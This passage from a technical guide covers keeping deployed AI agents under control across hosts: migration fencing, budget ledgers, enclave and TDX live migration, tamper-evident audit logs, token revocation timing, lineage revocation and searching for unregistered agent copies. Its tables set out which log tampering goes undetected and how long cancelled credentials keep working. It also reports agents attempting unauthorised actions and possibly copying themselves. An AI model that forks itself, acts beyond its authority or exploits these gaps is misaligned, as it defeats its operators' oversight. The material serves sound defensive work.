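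He and Yu checked a simplified model of their protocol across 2.8 million states and found no violation of its rules. The protocol guarantees safety but not availability, so an agent may have to wait a long time. The guarantees also cover only the agent's own state. A payment to a supplier, for example, happens in another system, so no local transaction can include it.

After Dublin becomes active, Frankfurt may reconnect with a queue of old work. The payment service can refuse Frankfurt's new requests because their epoch is out of date, but Frankfurt may also have sent a payment just before the fence and never received an answer. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem. Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 units and has spent 30, and the unanswered payment is for another 30. If the ledger returns that 30 to the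 budget after a timeout, the Dublin agent can spend 70. If the Frankfurt payment then completes, total spending can reach 30 + 30 + 70 = 130 units.

To prevent this, the ledger counts an uncertain payment against the budget until somebody settles it. Each unit belongs to exactly one category, and the categories must always add up to the amount the company issued:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

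40 + 0 + 0 + 30 + 30 + 0 = 100

The Dublin agent can spend 40 units for now. If the payment service confirms the payment, the 30 uncertain units count as spent. They return to the budget only if there is proof that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later. Starting a new epoch doesn't prove this, because it blocks later requests from Frankfurt but doesn't undo earlier ones. If nobody can find out what happened, the company can write the units off.

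Zhu and Wang tested this design with model checkers and with two database processes that they crashed on purpose. The budget limit held in the failures they tried, and the checks detected a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. The result depends on the payment service returning accurate answers and recognising repeated requests.

### Stopping the agent or risking two copies

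An operator might want both copies to keep working while the connection between them is down. Zhu and Wang show why they can't both draw on the same money during that time. If one unit is left, the copy in Frankfurt can't tell whether the copy in Dublin has already spent it, so any rule that lets the Frankfurt copy spend the unit will sometimes let both copies spend it.

The company can avoid this by dividing the money in advance, for instance 20 units for Frankfurt and 50 for Dublin. Each copy can then work alone up to its share, but a copy that runs out has to wait, even if the other has money left. The arrangement is also a fork, which the invoice agent's placement policy forbids.

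For payments, stopping the agent is usually better than risking two active copies. A few hours' delay might annoy a supplier or lead to a late fee, but two active copies could pay the same invoice twice or send a supplier contradictory emails. A shared budget limits the money at risk but doesn't prevent either mistake.

The balance is different for an agent that monitors the temperature in a cold store and raises an alarm. A second alarm does little harm, but a gap in monitoring could ruin the stock, so the operator might reasonably let two copies run. The invoice agent could combine the two approaches. Both copies could read and sort invoices during an outage, as long as neither can pay them until the operator knows which one has the authority.

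### Moving protected memory while a program runs

Zhao and Zhao's protocol restarts an agent from saved files. Live migration instead transfers a running program's memory, so the program continues almost where it left off. This is harder when the hardware protects the memory, because the host's ordinary migration tools can't read it.

*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes TALOS, a system for moving programs that run inside enclaves, the protected areas of memory that Intel's SGX provides. The source machine suspends the program and sends its encrypted state to the target machine. The target launches the program and records how it is laid out in memory and which requests it makes to the operating system while reloading its state. A hash of this evidence goes back to the source. If the hash matches the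 expected value, the source terminates the original program; otherwise, the source aborts the migration.

This order avoids destroying the only working copy too early, but the target has already launched the program when it sends the evidence in the last message. If that message were lost and the source resumed the original, two copies could run. To prevent this, the source would have to stay suspended until it learned the outcome, as Frankfurt does.

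TALOS also tries to prevent cloning. Vasileaidis and colleagues give the example of a program that limits password guesses, in which an attacker who runs several clones gets a separate allowance from each. Forked invoice agents might each provide a separate allowance in the same way. To prevent this, each machine keeps a register of the enclaves it is running and blocks a second instance of the same one. A nonce in each migration prevents replays of old state. But each machine updates its own register, so the company would still need a common record to find a copy on a third machine.

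Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Vasileaidis and colleagues report that a migration on SGX takes about 550 milliseconds in total, although their average times for the three phases add up to about 807 milliseconds. Their system took roughly twice as long as rsync, a common copying tool without these checks, excluding network delays. It does not defend against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

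Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, now also supports live migration. Its rules allow only one instance of the virtual machine to run at any time. Most of the memory moves while the source is still running. The source then stops, and the processor's state and recently changed memory follow during a short blackout. The destination can start only after it receives a start token, and by then the source can no longer run. Any remaining memory arrives afterwards.

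Enforcing those rules takes a lot of code. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, report that live migration and another new feature added 34,862 lines to the software that customers must trust. The Google team found one flaw that let the host's management software fully compromise a protected machine, and four that could leak the TDX software's confidential memory. Intel has fixed all five, and the team found no evidence that anyone had used them against Google's customers.

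A virtual machine moved this way takes no part in the move and receives no signal that it is happening, so the invoice agent's harness would not pause, request new credentials or report its new location. Its private keys would move with the machine's memory, so its old tokens would still work. That is convenient when a provider moves a machine within one data centre for maintenance. But after a move from Frankfurt to Dublin, the operator would have to replace the tokens, because they would still list Frankfurt as the approved region.

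## Recording where each agent runs and has run

After a live migration from Frankfurt to Dublin, the invoice agent's own notes could still list Frankfurt as its location, so the operator needs records that don't depend on the agent. A location register lists each agent's current host, while an audit log keeps a lasting record of events. If a supplier complains at noon about an email the agent sent at 09:10, before the move, the register will show that the agent is in Dublin, but only the log can show that it was in Frankfurt when it sent the email.

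### How a move changes the register and the log

The operator overwrites the register as the agent moves, but only adds to the log. With the epochs from the earlier migration, the two would change like this:

| Stage | Location register | New entries in the audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Frankfurt, active, epoch 7 | None |
| Fence | Frankfurt, fenced, epoch 8 | The approval and the change of epoch |
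| Transfer | Moving to Dublin; no copy may act | The stop in Frankfurt and the hash of the memory |
| Activation | Dublin, active, epoch 9 | The admission result, the new token and the start |
| No reply from Dublin | Unclear; no other copy may start | The request and the time limit that passed |

If the deployment service crashes after updating only the register or only the log, the two will disagree. The operator can prevent this by making both changes in one database transaction, or by writing the log entry first and building the register from the log. The second method also lets the operator rebuild a damaged register.

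The register needs a row for each running copy of an agent. If each agent had only one row, starting a second copy in Dublin while the first was still running in Frankfurt would overwrite the Frankfurt location, and the fork would look like a migration. Each row should also include the time when the host last confirmed that the copy was running. A host that loses power can't report that its agent has stopped, so an old confirmation time may be the only sign.

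### Why the agent shouldn't write its own entries

An agent can record the wrong host by mistake. If its operator restores its saved memory on a new machine, the notes in that memory will name the old host. A prompt injection could also lead the model to write a false entry. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) keeps the store of audit records separate from the agent for a related reason. The records an agent makes of itself can be useful, but its operator could later dispute them, so they don't give an outsider firm proof.

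The host and the credential issuer are better placed to write the entries. The program that admits the agent to the Dublin host can detect when the harness starts and stops. The issuer can record which certificate was used to request a token and when, but its records can't show whether an agent has stopped or is only idle. If both write entries, and neither can edit the other's, an auditor can compare them. If the Dublin host concealed the agent's arrival, the auditor would find the issuer's entry for a token request from Dublin but no matching start entry from the host.

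Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe an arrangement without an external store. Each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of any agent it deals with, over their existing connection. This puts more trust in each operator, who controls both an agent and its records. But if the supplier in Cork had copies of the invoice agent's records, the wholesale company's operator couldn't quietly change them.

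### What a movement record contains

A movement record should let an auditor identify which copy moved, who allowed the move and what arrived. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the identities of a model, a configured agent, a running workload and a delegated authority. One configured agent may run as thousands of workloads at once, so its name alone doesn't show which copy moved. According to figures they cite, 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which can make even different agents hard to tell apart in a log.

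Operators can already get some of the fields from two sources. The first is the cloud provider's audit log of requests to its own services, such as CloudTrail on AWS. The second is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. The table compares a full movement record with CloudTrail's entry for starting a virtual machine and with OpenTelemetry's standard fields.

| Field | Invoice agent's value | CloudTrail | OpenTelemetry |
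|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and instance | Invoice agent, copy 2 | The new machine's identifier | Names for the agent and the running instance |
| Parent instance | Copy 1 | No | The parent operation, but not the parent copy |
| Principal | The finance manager | The AWS user or role that made the request | A user identifier, without the delegation |
| Task | Checking suppliers' invoices | No | An identifier for the trace or conversation |
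| Source and destination | Frankfurt host, Dublin host | The destination region and machine | The host that is sending the data |
| Approval and policy version | Approval 31, policy 12 | No | No |
| Attestation result | Passed at 09:23 | No | No |
| Code and state hashes | One for the harness, one for the memory | The machine image's identifier | A container image's identifier |
| Times | Stop, transfer and start | Time of the request | Start and end of each operation |
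| Outcome | Running in Dublin | Whether AWS accepted the request | Whether the operation succeeded |

A CloudTrail entry is good evidence that somebody started a machine, because AWS writes the entry and the agent can't change it. CloudTrail records little about what the machine did next. If an agent moves to a machine that is already running, there might be no new start entry.

OpenTelemetry groups operations into traces. Each operation, called a span, has its own identifier and usually the identifier of the span that led to it, so an auditor can follow a payment back to the invoice that prompted it. But the harness normally supplies this data itself. Many operators also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, which is enough for finding slow software but not for an audit. Kühlewind and Birkholz think the web's existing format for passing trace identifiers between services could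 be a starting point, but would need extra fields for identity, delegation and the state of an agent's permissions.

Developers can add custom fields to OpenTelemetry for the approval and the policy version. The deployment service should fill them in, since it made the decision.

### How to detect changes to a log

A log is of limited use as evidence if its administrator can edit it unnoticed. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

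hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i. A TPM extends its registers in the same way. If someone changes entry 57, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can change entry 57 and recompute those hashes, and then nobody can detect the change from the chain unless someone kept an old hash elsewhere.

If the Dublin host signs its entries with a private key, nobody without the key can write entries in its name or alter the ones it wrote. Signatures don't prevent an administrator from deleting the newest entries from the log, because the remaining entries are still genuine and form a valid chain.

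An external append-only log can reveal that entries have been cut. Another organisation runs it, accepts the hash of each signed entry and returns a receipt proving that the entry was in the log at a certain position. Kühlewind and Birkholz call this a transparency log and base theirs on SCITT, an IETF design for recording signed statements. The operator must also be unable to show different histories to different auditors without detection. Receipts can be short because the log can arrange its hashes in a tree, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes.

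| What someone does to the log | Hash chain alone | Signed entries | External receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one old entry | Detects it | Detect it | Detect it |
| Changes an entry and recomputes the later hashes | Misses it | Detect it, unless the person has the key | Detect it |
| Adds an entry in another host's name | Misses it | Detect it | Miss it, unless the external log checks signatures |
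| Deletes the newest entries | Misses it | Miss it | Detect it |
| Never records an event | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it |

The deletion will be discovered only if an auditor compares the company's log with the external one or a receipt holder asks for the missing entry.

Nothing in the table detects an event that nobody recorded. A host can write an entry every minute to show that its logging works and still leave out the start of a second agent. The best protection is a record kept by another party to the event, such as the issuer, the payment service or the model provider.

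### The IETF audit proposal

Kühlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, want organisations to keep records that can be combined. They give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The three agents' ordinary logs might each show a successful booking without showing which agent departed from the request.

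The draft proposes four types of record:

- An interaction record contains what a person asked for, approved or refused, and what the agent replied.
- An action record describes a call to a tool or service at the point where it took effect.
- A delegation record identifies who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- An authorisation transition record gives an agent's permissions before and after a change, along with the cause.

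A shared trace identifier links the records, and each record also refers to the event before it. If the finance manager approved a payment of 30 units, her approval would be an interaction record, and the payment would be an action record that refers to it. An auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment by replaying the authorisation transitions in order. For example, the invoice agent was not allowed to do anything at 09:21, between the fence and the start in Dublin.

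Each party records its own part. A service should record the request it received, not the agent's description of it. The architecture treats the agent as untrusted and the record store as only partly trusted, so it checks the store against the services' own records and, for important actions, against a transparency log. If one transparency log might be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several and comparing them.

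None of the four record types covers a change of host, and the sample action record has no field for one. Under the draft, an action record can include attestation evidence about the machine it came from, or state that none was available. The wholesale company could use that evidence to connect a payment with the Dublin host, but it would still have to add the move's source and destination and what happened to the old copy.

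The draft's samples, which Kühlewind and Birkholz describe as placeholders, also show why the details need more work. The text puts the user in a token's `sub` field, but the sample token puts the agent there. Red Hat's demonstration has the same kind of inconsistency. In another sample, an agent whose recorded permission is to write to a calendar gives a sub-agent permission to send email. The agent may have had a second token, but an auditor with only these records couldn't tell where the email permission came from.

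They acknowledge that the architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators in every role collude. It also doesn't address the model's alignment. It is designed to establish afterwards what happened, so it doesn't block actions in progress.

Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group. The request listed six existing protocols or families of standards to build on, and only the data model for the records was to be entirely new. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and its history gives no reason. Three of the five sessions of this kind at the IETF's July meeting were about AI agents (IETF, 2026), so the subject was evidently no obstacle.

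The AUDIT session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's agenda allowed no presentations of draft solutions. It set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, then ten minutes for the chairs to put questions to the room. The agenda shows what the chairs planned to ask, but not how participants answered or whether a working group will follow. Even if participants supported the work, a charter would normally still need review by the IETF's steering group. The 7 September version of the architecture is an individual draft that expires on 11 March 2027.

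NIST is at a similarly early stage. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST received about 650 responses to a concept paper on agents' identity and authority, and that people in the field still have to work out what evidence to require and when.

### Log entries with hardware evidence

A signature shows which key signed a log entry, but not whether someone had altered the software that used the key. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) compares an agent's own log to the logbook an aircraft's crew write themselves. Sokolov proposes tying each entry to an attestation of the machine, as the equivalent of the aircraft's sealed flight recorder.

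Sokolov tested the idea with a program that imitates a TPM, on a single workstation. The program recorded a simulated boot in four registers, one of which contained a value standing for the model. The test then hashed the outcome of an invented agent action and put the hash into a signed TPM quote together with a new nonce. A small verifier checked four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved machine state and new nonce | Attested |
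| A different value in the model's register | Contested: the signature was valid, but the state didn't match |
| An old quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected |

A separate check determines whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. Combining the two answers gives nine possible verdicts. The test produced only three of them because its invented action was always authorised. An authorised but contested action is the most interesting result, since the log looks correct but the machine's state contradicts it.

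The test shows that the pieces can work together. As Sokolov stresses, it gives no evidence about security on real hardware, because the TPM was software, the verifier was a simplified stand-in, and nobody measured an actual model. Checking the quote can reveal that someone replaced the outcome later. But if the harness reported a payment that never happened, the TPM would sign the hash of that false report, just as it would sign false coordinates.

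For the invoice agent, the model's register would be the hardest part to reproduce, because a TPM in Dublin can't measure a model running on its provider's servers. Even if the provider supplied its own attestation, an auditor couldn't always confirm an answer by rerunning the model, because many models generate text partly at random. Sokolov's method ties an answer to a particular machine state without requiring anyone to reproduce the answer.

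Speed limits how often an operator can request TPM quotes. Rezabek and colleagues measured 0.55 seconds per quote on a physical TPM, so 10,000 quotes would take more than an hour and a half. An operator could instead request one quote every few minutes for the latest hash in the chain, which covers all the entries before it.

### Reconstructing one day from eight entries

Suppose an auditor wants to know where the invoice agent was on the day of its move. A control server runs the deployment service, the authorisation server and the payment service. The other records come from the Frankfurt and Dublin hosts. There should be eight entries, but one has disappeared, and one host's clock is wrong. Sorted by the times written in them, with invented values, they look like this:

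| Entry | Host | Written time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-101 | Control | 09:00 | Issues token 4811 to the Frankfurt certificate, epoch 7 |
| D-11 | Dublin | 09:11 | Admits the agent; the memory's hash is a41c, as in the move order |
| D-12 | Dublin | 09:14 | Starts the agent with token 4812 |
| C-102 | Control | 09:18 | Approves the move and raises the epoch to 8 |
| F-57 | Frankfurt | Missing | Missing |
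| F-58 | Frankfurt | 09:22 | Sends the memory, with hash a41c |
| C-103 | Control | 09:25 | Issues token 4812 to the Dublin certificate, epoch 9 |
| C-104 | Control | 10:05 | Pays 20 units with token 4812, leaving 40 |

The Dublin clock must be slow, because D-12 refers to a token that didn't exist until 09:25, and D-11 contains the hash of memory that left Frankfurt at 09:22. If these times were right, the agent would have started in Dublin four minutes before anyone approved the move, while the Frankfurt copy was still running, which would be an unapproved fork.

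The auditor can estimate how slow Dublin's clock was. Dublin admitted the agent after the memory left at 09:22 and before the issuer supplied the token at 09:25, since the host requests a token only for an agent it has admitted. Dublin's clock recorded the admission at 09:11, so it was between 11 and 14 minutes slow. The same correction moves the agent's start from 09:14 to between 09:25 and 09:28. These estimates assume that the other two clocks were right and that Dublin's error didn't change between the admission and the start.

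The missing entry is harder to deal with. The Frankfurt log goes from entry 56, written the evening before, to entry 58, which contains the hash of a missing entry. Entry 57 therefore existed, and from its position it probably recorded the agent's stop. If a backup includes a copy, the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the value in entry 58.

Without that copy, the auditor has a recorded start in Dublin but no recorded stop in Frankfurt, and a fork would leave the same records. Because of the epoch, the payment service would have refused requests from Frankfurt from 09:18, and the only later payment used Dublin's token. So a surviving Frankfurt copy couldn't have paid anyone through the company's service, but it could have kept reading invoices or writing to suppliers. The auditor could ask the model provider for its records, because requests from the Frankfurt address after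 09:22 would suggest that a copy was still running there.

If the Frankfurt host had never recorded the stop, the memory transfer would have been entry 57. The numbers and hashes would still have matched, so the auditor would have had no sign that anything was missing from the log.

### Privacy and storage

An audit log brings together information that companies otherwise keep separate. The invoice agent's log could contain prices, bank details, the names of suppliers' staff and the reasons for disputing a bill. The problem is more serious for agents that act for private individuals. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares visiting several airlines' websites with instructing an agent. The instruction might reveal a medical condition, a budget, and a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about.

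The identifiers that link records also let services link a person's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where the services don't need to match their records. Identifiers can also be encrypted so that only a chosen auditor can read them. When the invoice agent contacts the supplier in Cork, the wholesale company could replace the internal delegation chain with an arbitrary number and keep a record of what the number stands for in its own store. Otherwise the supplier might learn which people and agents had handled the invoice, and roughly how large the process was.

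An external log should receive only a hash of a sensitive record. The company can then delete the record once it no longer needs it, without breaking the chain. If the record contains only something predictable, such as an amount between 1 and 100 units, someone with the hash could recover it by trying every value. The company should therefore add a secret random value before hashing and delete that value along with the record. The external log still reveals that something happened at a certain time.

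Movement records take up almost no space, perhaps a few kilobytes for an agent that moves a few times a month. Conversations with the model are far larger, partly because the harness resends much of the same text at every step. If the invoice agent made 2,000 calls a day with 50 kilobytes of text each, full copies would come to 100 megabytes a day, or about 36 gigabytes a year. The operator can reduce this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash. The company could also keep movement records for years and full conversations for months, since it may need to know where the agent ran long after the wording of an old prompt no longer matters.

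### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, must keep the logs it controls for the same minimum period.

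These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants or assessing an individual's creditworthiness. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

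Checking suppliers' invoices isn't on the Act's list, so the invoice agent probably falls outside these duties. If the company also used it to decide which private customers could buy on credit, it would probably fall within them. The general logging duty covers events that help identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't specifically require a record of the host, but an operator that moves agents between countries would find it hard to investigate an incident without one.

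Other laws may apply sooner. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the United States and the EU's second Payment Services Directive as requiring companies to show who carried out a transaction and who authorised it. Tax and accounting rules can require a company to keep the records behind an invoice for several years. Data protection law, however, limits how long a company may keep personal data without a reason.

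Default settings may not meet even the six-month minimum. CloudTrail's built-in event history covers 90 days, so a company that relied on it could lose the record of an agent's move to Dublin before anyone had a reason to look for it. To keep the entries longer, the company has to send them to its own storage, preferably in an account that neither the agent nor its operator can change.

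## Revoking permission and finding agents where nobody approved them

Suppose the company's logs show that a machine missing from the location register is using the invoice agent's credentials. Somebody may have copied the agent, or the agent may have started a second copy itself. The operator can find out which later, because the unknown copy can keep writing to suppliers and spending money until the agent's authority ends.

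### The order of response

| Step | What the operator does | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new credentials | Sets the authorisation server and SPIRE to refuse every request in the agent's name | Otherwise a copy can replace each token as the operator cancels it |
| 2. Cancel current credentials | Cancels the agent's tokens and certificates, and raises the epoch at the payment service | Earlier tokens may still work |
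| 3. Fence known copies | Pauses the Dublin machine and cuts its network connections | A known copy may have logins that the company didn't issue |
| 4. Find descendants | Follows the delegation records to every sub-agent | Sub-agents have credentials in their own names |
| 5. Compare the register with what is running | Checks processes, accounts and network traffic | An unregistered copy has no delegation record to follow |
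| 6. Preserve evidence | Copies disks, memory and logs to a separate account | Hosts and providers delete old logs on a schedule |
| 7. Restart | Starts a new agent under a new grant | An undiscovered copy may still have the old one |

The operator can easily destroy evidence before reaching step 6, so it should pause machines rather than delete them. A snapshot of a machine's memory will contain the agent's keys, which is another reason to cancel the keys first.

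*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which an agent automatically loses its credentials if its mandate expires, its host fails a repeated attestation or its chain of action records breaks. A program on the host also listens for cancellations from the company's identity service and destroys the matching keys. This works only on hosts running the program, so it wouldn't reach a copy of the agent's files on a stranger's laptop.

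The operator also has to choose how much to cancel. The Cloud Security Alliance describes four levels: one token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task, or all tokens across a delegation chain. Cancelling one token is enough if somebody finds it in a log file and nothing else has leaked. An unexplained copy of the agent calls for cancelling all tokens across the delegation chain.

Zhu and Wang require the restart to have a grant from an authority that doesn't depend on the cancelled lineage. Their ledger accepts the new grant only when the ledger lists no active agent from that lineage. The operator should also review the old notes before loading them, in case an instruction in them caused the trouble.

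### How long a cancelled permission keeps working

Many services check a token offline. They verify the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they don't learn that the operator has cancelled the token. They also usually accept a token slightly after it expires, because clocks on different machines disagree. If an agent takes v actions per second, a token lasts T seconds and the service tolerates a clock difference of ε seconds, the greatest number of actions after cancellation is

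n = v × (T + ε)

A 15-minute token with one minute of tolerance can work for 16 minutes. In the worst case, the operator cancels it just after the agent receives it, and the agent can still take 480 actions at one every two seconds. If the operator cancels it halfway through the 15 minutes, the agent has eight and a half minutes and 255 actions left. For a one-hour token with the same tolerance, the worst case is 1,830 actions.

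When an agent works quickly, even a short delay in revoking its permission can let many calls through. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that an agent making 100 calls per second can make about 6,000 during a 60-second delay. The invoice agent's payments would stop at once because the payment service checks the epoch, but a mail server that checked tokens offline could still accept hundreds of emails to suppliers.

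The simplest remedy is to shorten the token's lifetime. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a default of five minutes, which would cut the worst case to 180 actions with the same clock tolerance. The agent would then have to renew its token 288 times a day, and legitimate work would stop if the issuer were unavailable for more than a few minutes.

To end a token before it expires, services need either a stored list of cancellations or an online check of each request. The supplier in Cork faced the same choice. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) proposes storing the cancellations, though its prototype has only expiry dates and key replacement. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) recommends refusing high-consequence actions when a service can't get up-to-date information. It also limits how long a service may rely on a stored answer, and has the service record which version of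 the cancellation list it used for each decision, so that an investigator can tell whether the service ignored a cancellation or hadn't received it.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a method that doesn't require a cancellation to reach anyone. A parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. Its sub-agents must attach a recent heartbeat to each request, and the service checks the signature and age using a stored public key and its own clock. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and every descendant's requests soon fail. The longest delay is

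W = maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error

A maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of 10 seconds and a clock error of one second add up to 41 seconds, enough time for the invoice agent to take about 20 actions. The invoice agent has no parent agent to send the heartbeats, but the deployment service could send them.

| Method | Longest delay while the network works | What happens when the network fails |
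|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, checked offline | 16 minutes | The limit stays at 16 minutes; a legitimate agent that can't renew its token also stops |
| Online check of every request | Until the next request | The service must refuse everyone or accept requests it can't check |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, valid for 30 | 41 seconds | The limit stays at 41 seconds; legitimate agents that receive no heartbeats also stop |

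Deochake tested the method with five agents that used GPT-4o-mini. After their parent was stopped, agents with one-hour tokens made 175 tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. Both groups made about four calls a second, so heartbeats shorten the period of unauthorised work but don't slow the work during that period. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

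Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth with one-hour tokens. Compared with the 15-minute token above, the improvement is about 23-fold.

Agents also depend on the network to deliver heartbeats. In a simulation where the network lost 10 per cent of messages, services wrongly refused only 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests, but an outage of about 40 seconds would stop every agent. A parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover an outage, but its sub-agents could then keep using them after a shutdown. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats until the services receive a replacement key over the network.

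Stopping a single sub-agent is less reliable than stopping all of them. In Deochake's design, the parent stops one sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. But the heartbeat is the same for every sub-agent, so the excluded one could use a copy passed on by another. To prevent this, the company would need a separate list of cancelled sub-agents.

### Why an acknowledgement isn't enough

If a cancellation has to travel to the services, the operator needs to know when it has taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages. The issuer records the cancellation, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement, and a receiver stores the message. Every gateway that controls access to tools must then apply the cancellation, and no forbidden action may take effect.

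The experimenters tested the gap between the fourth and fifth stages on 16 rented machines. Two receivers each passed cancellations to four gateways, and the experimenters blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each message, but its gateways did not receive the cancellations and let 112 of 225 calls take effect in each of 30 rounds. After the experimenters restored the connection, no further calls took effect.

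The proportion doesn't generalise beyond this test, because the experimenters had assigned those 112 calls to the cut-off gateways. But the test shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. The wholesale company should get a confirmation from each service that accepts the agent's tokens, then check the services' records for later actions by the agent. Even these checks cover only the services on the company's list, as Liu, Yu and Zhang acknowledge.

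### Revoking a whole lineage

Suppose the invoice agent and a purchasing agent have both delegated work to a delivery-checking agent, which has started a translation agent. If the company withdraws only the invoice agent's delegation, the delivery agent can still work for the purchasing agent. But if the purchasing agent's authority came from the invoice agent, everything should stop.

A list of current permissions can't distinguish these cases, because the same four agents can act in both. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves how much such a list can leave out. If a company authorises the first of ten agents and each agent authorises the next, 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 further delegations could skip ahead along the chain. None would change who can act today, but any of them could determine who keeps access after a cancellation. So 2⁴⁵ different histories, about 35 trillion, produce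 the same list. Recording which of the 45 delegations exist takes only 45 bits, so there is little reason not to do it.

The record shouldn't be kept in the agent's own memory. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a cancellation. Four openly available models, working from a short summary of events, got both cases right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When given a trusted decision from an outside ledger, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from summaries. The summaries were identical for both cases in a pair, so the models failed because they lacked information, not because they reasoned poorly. A harness that summarises old conversations to save space could lose the same information.

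Models also made mistakes when they kept the record themselves. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from a record it had updated as events arrived, compared with 94 from an exact ledger. In another test, the model attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two runs. All eight took effect when the check was only advisory, and none did when a gate outside the model enforced it.

With a complete record, the company can calculate who should lose authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph G. If reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace a path of valid delegations back to a trusted source, then withdrawing delegation e should stop

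T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

T is the set of agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example with an independent purchasing agent, T is empty because the delivery agent and its translator still have a path. A simpler rule that stops the delivery agent and everything below it would stop both.

If the company withdraws both delegations to the delivery agent at once, both agents should stop. A program that considered each withdrawal separately would find that neither withdrawal stops an agent, so it would leave both agents running. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have stopped in about 21 per cent of the combinations tested. The company therefore has to remove all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before it calculates which agents still have a path.

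Liu, Yu and Jiang also replayed 500 runs of agents built with LangGraph. In 320 withdrawals, an agent had a second valid delegation. Their method kept the agent working in all of these cases, while the simpler rule always stopped it. A rule that followed delegations only within one organisation failed to stop agents that should have been stopped in all 880 cases where authority had passed to another organisation, as it would if the translation agent belonged to the supplier in Cork. The workflows were controlled examples, so these counts don't show how common either mistake is in real companies. Their method assumes that one valid path is enough, which would be wrong for an action that needs two approvals.

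Stopping as few agents as possible suits an ordinary change, such as the end of a project. It is a poor choice when the invoice agent may be compromised, because the delivery agent may have stored instructions from it. In that case, the company should stop both agents, check the delivery agent's notes, and then restart it for the purchasing work.

Finding an agent's descendants also depends on the information each one carries. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives each link in the delegation chain an issuer, an instance identifier, a reference to its parent, its depth in the chain and an expiry time. If an agent in another organisation claims a parent, the parent's organisation has to consent. Otherwise someone with a stolen key could attach an agent to that organisation's chain.

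In Zhu and Wang's system, each agent's record includes all its ancestors, so if a descendant is offline during the search, the broker refuses it when it next attempts a protected action. Queued jobs also need attention. According to Zhu and Wang, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) requires an account of everything that still carries the old authority, but lets work with separate support continue.

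### Searching for unregistered agents

A copy that nobody recorded does not appear in the delegation graph, so the operator has to look for signs that it is running. No single source lists every running copy. If R is the set of copies in the register and A is the set of copies actually running, the unapproved copies are A \ R, and R \ A contains copies that have stopped but are still in the register.

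| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine lists for every account and region | A machine that nobody expected | A second agent on an approved machine; accounts outside the company |
| Process lists from each host | A second harness on an approved machine | A harness disguised as another program; hosts without monitoring |
| The credential issuer's log | A copy that requests new tokens | A copy that uses a saved login or API key |
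| The model provider's usage records | Requests on the company's account from an unknown address | A copy that uses another account or its own model |
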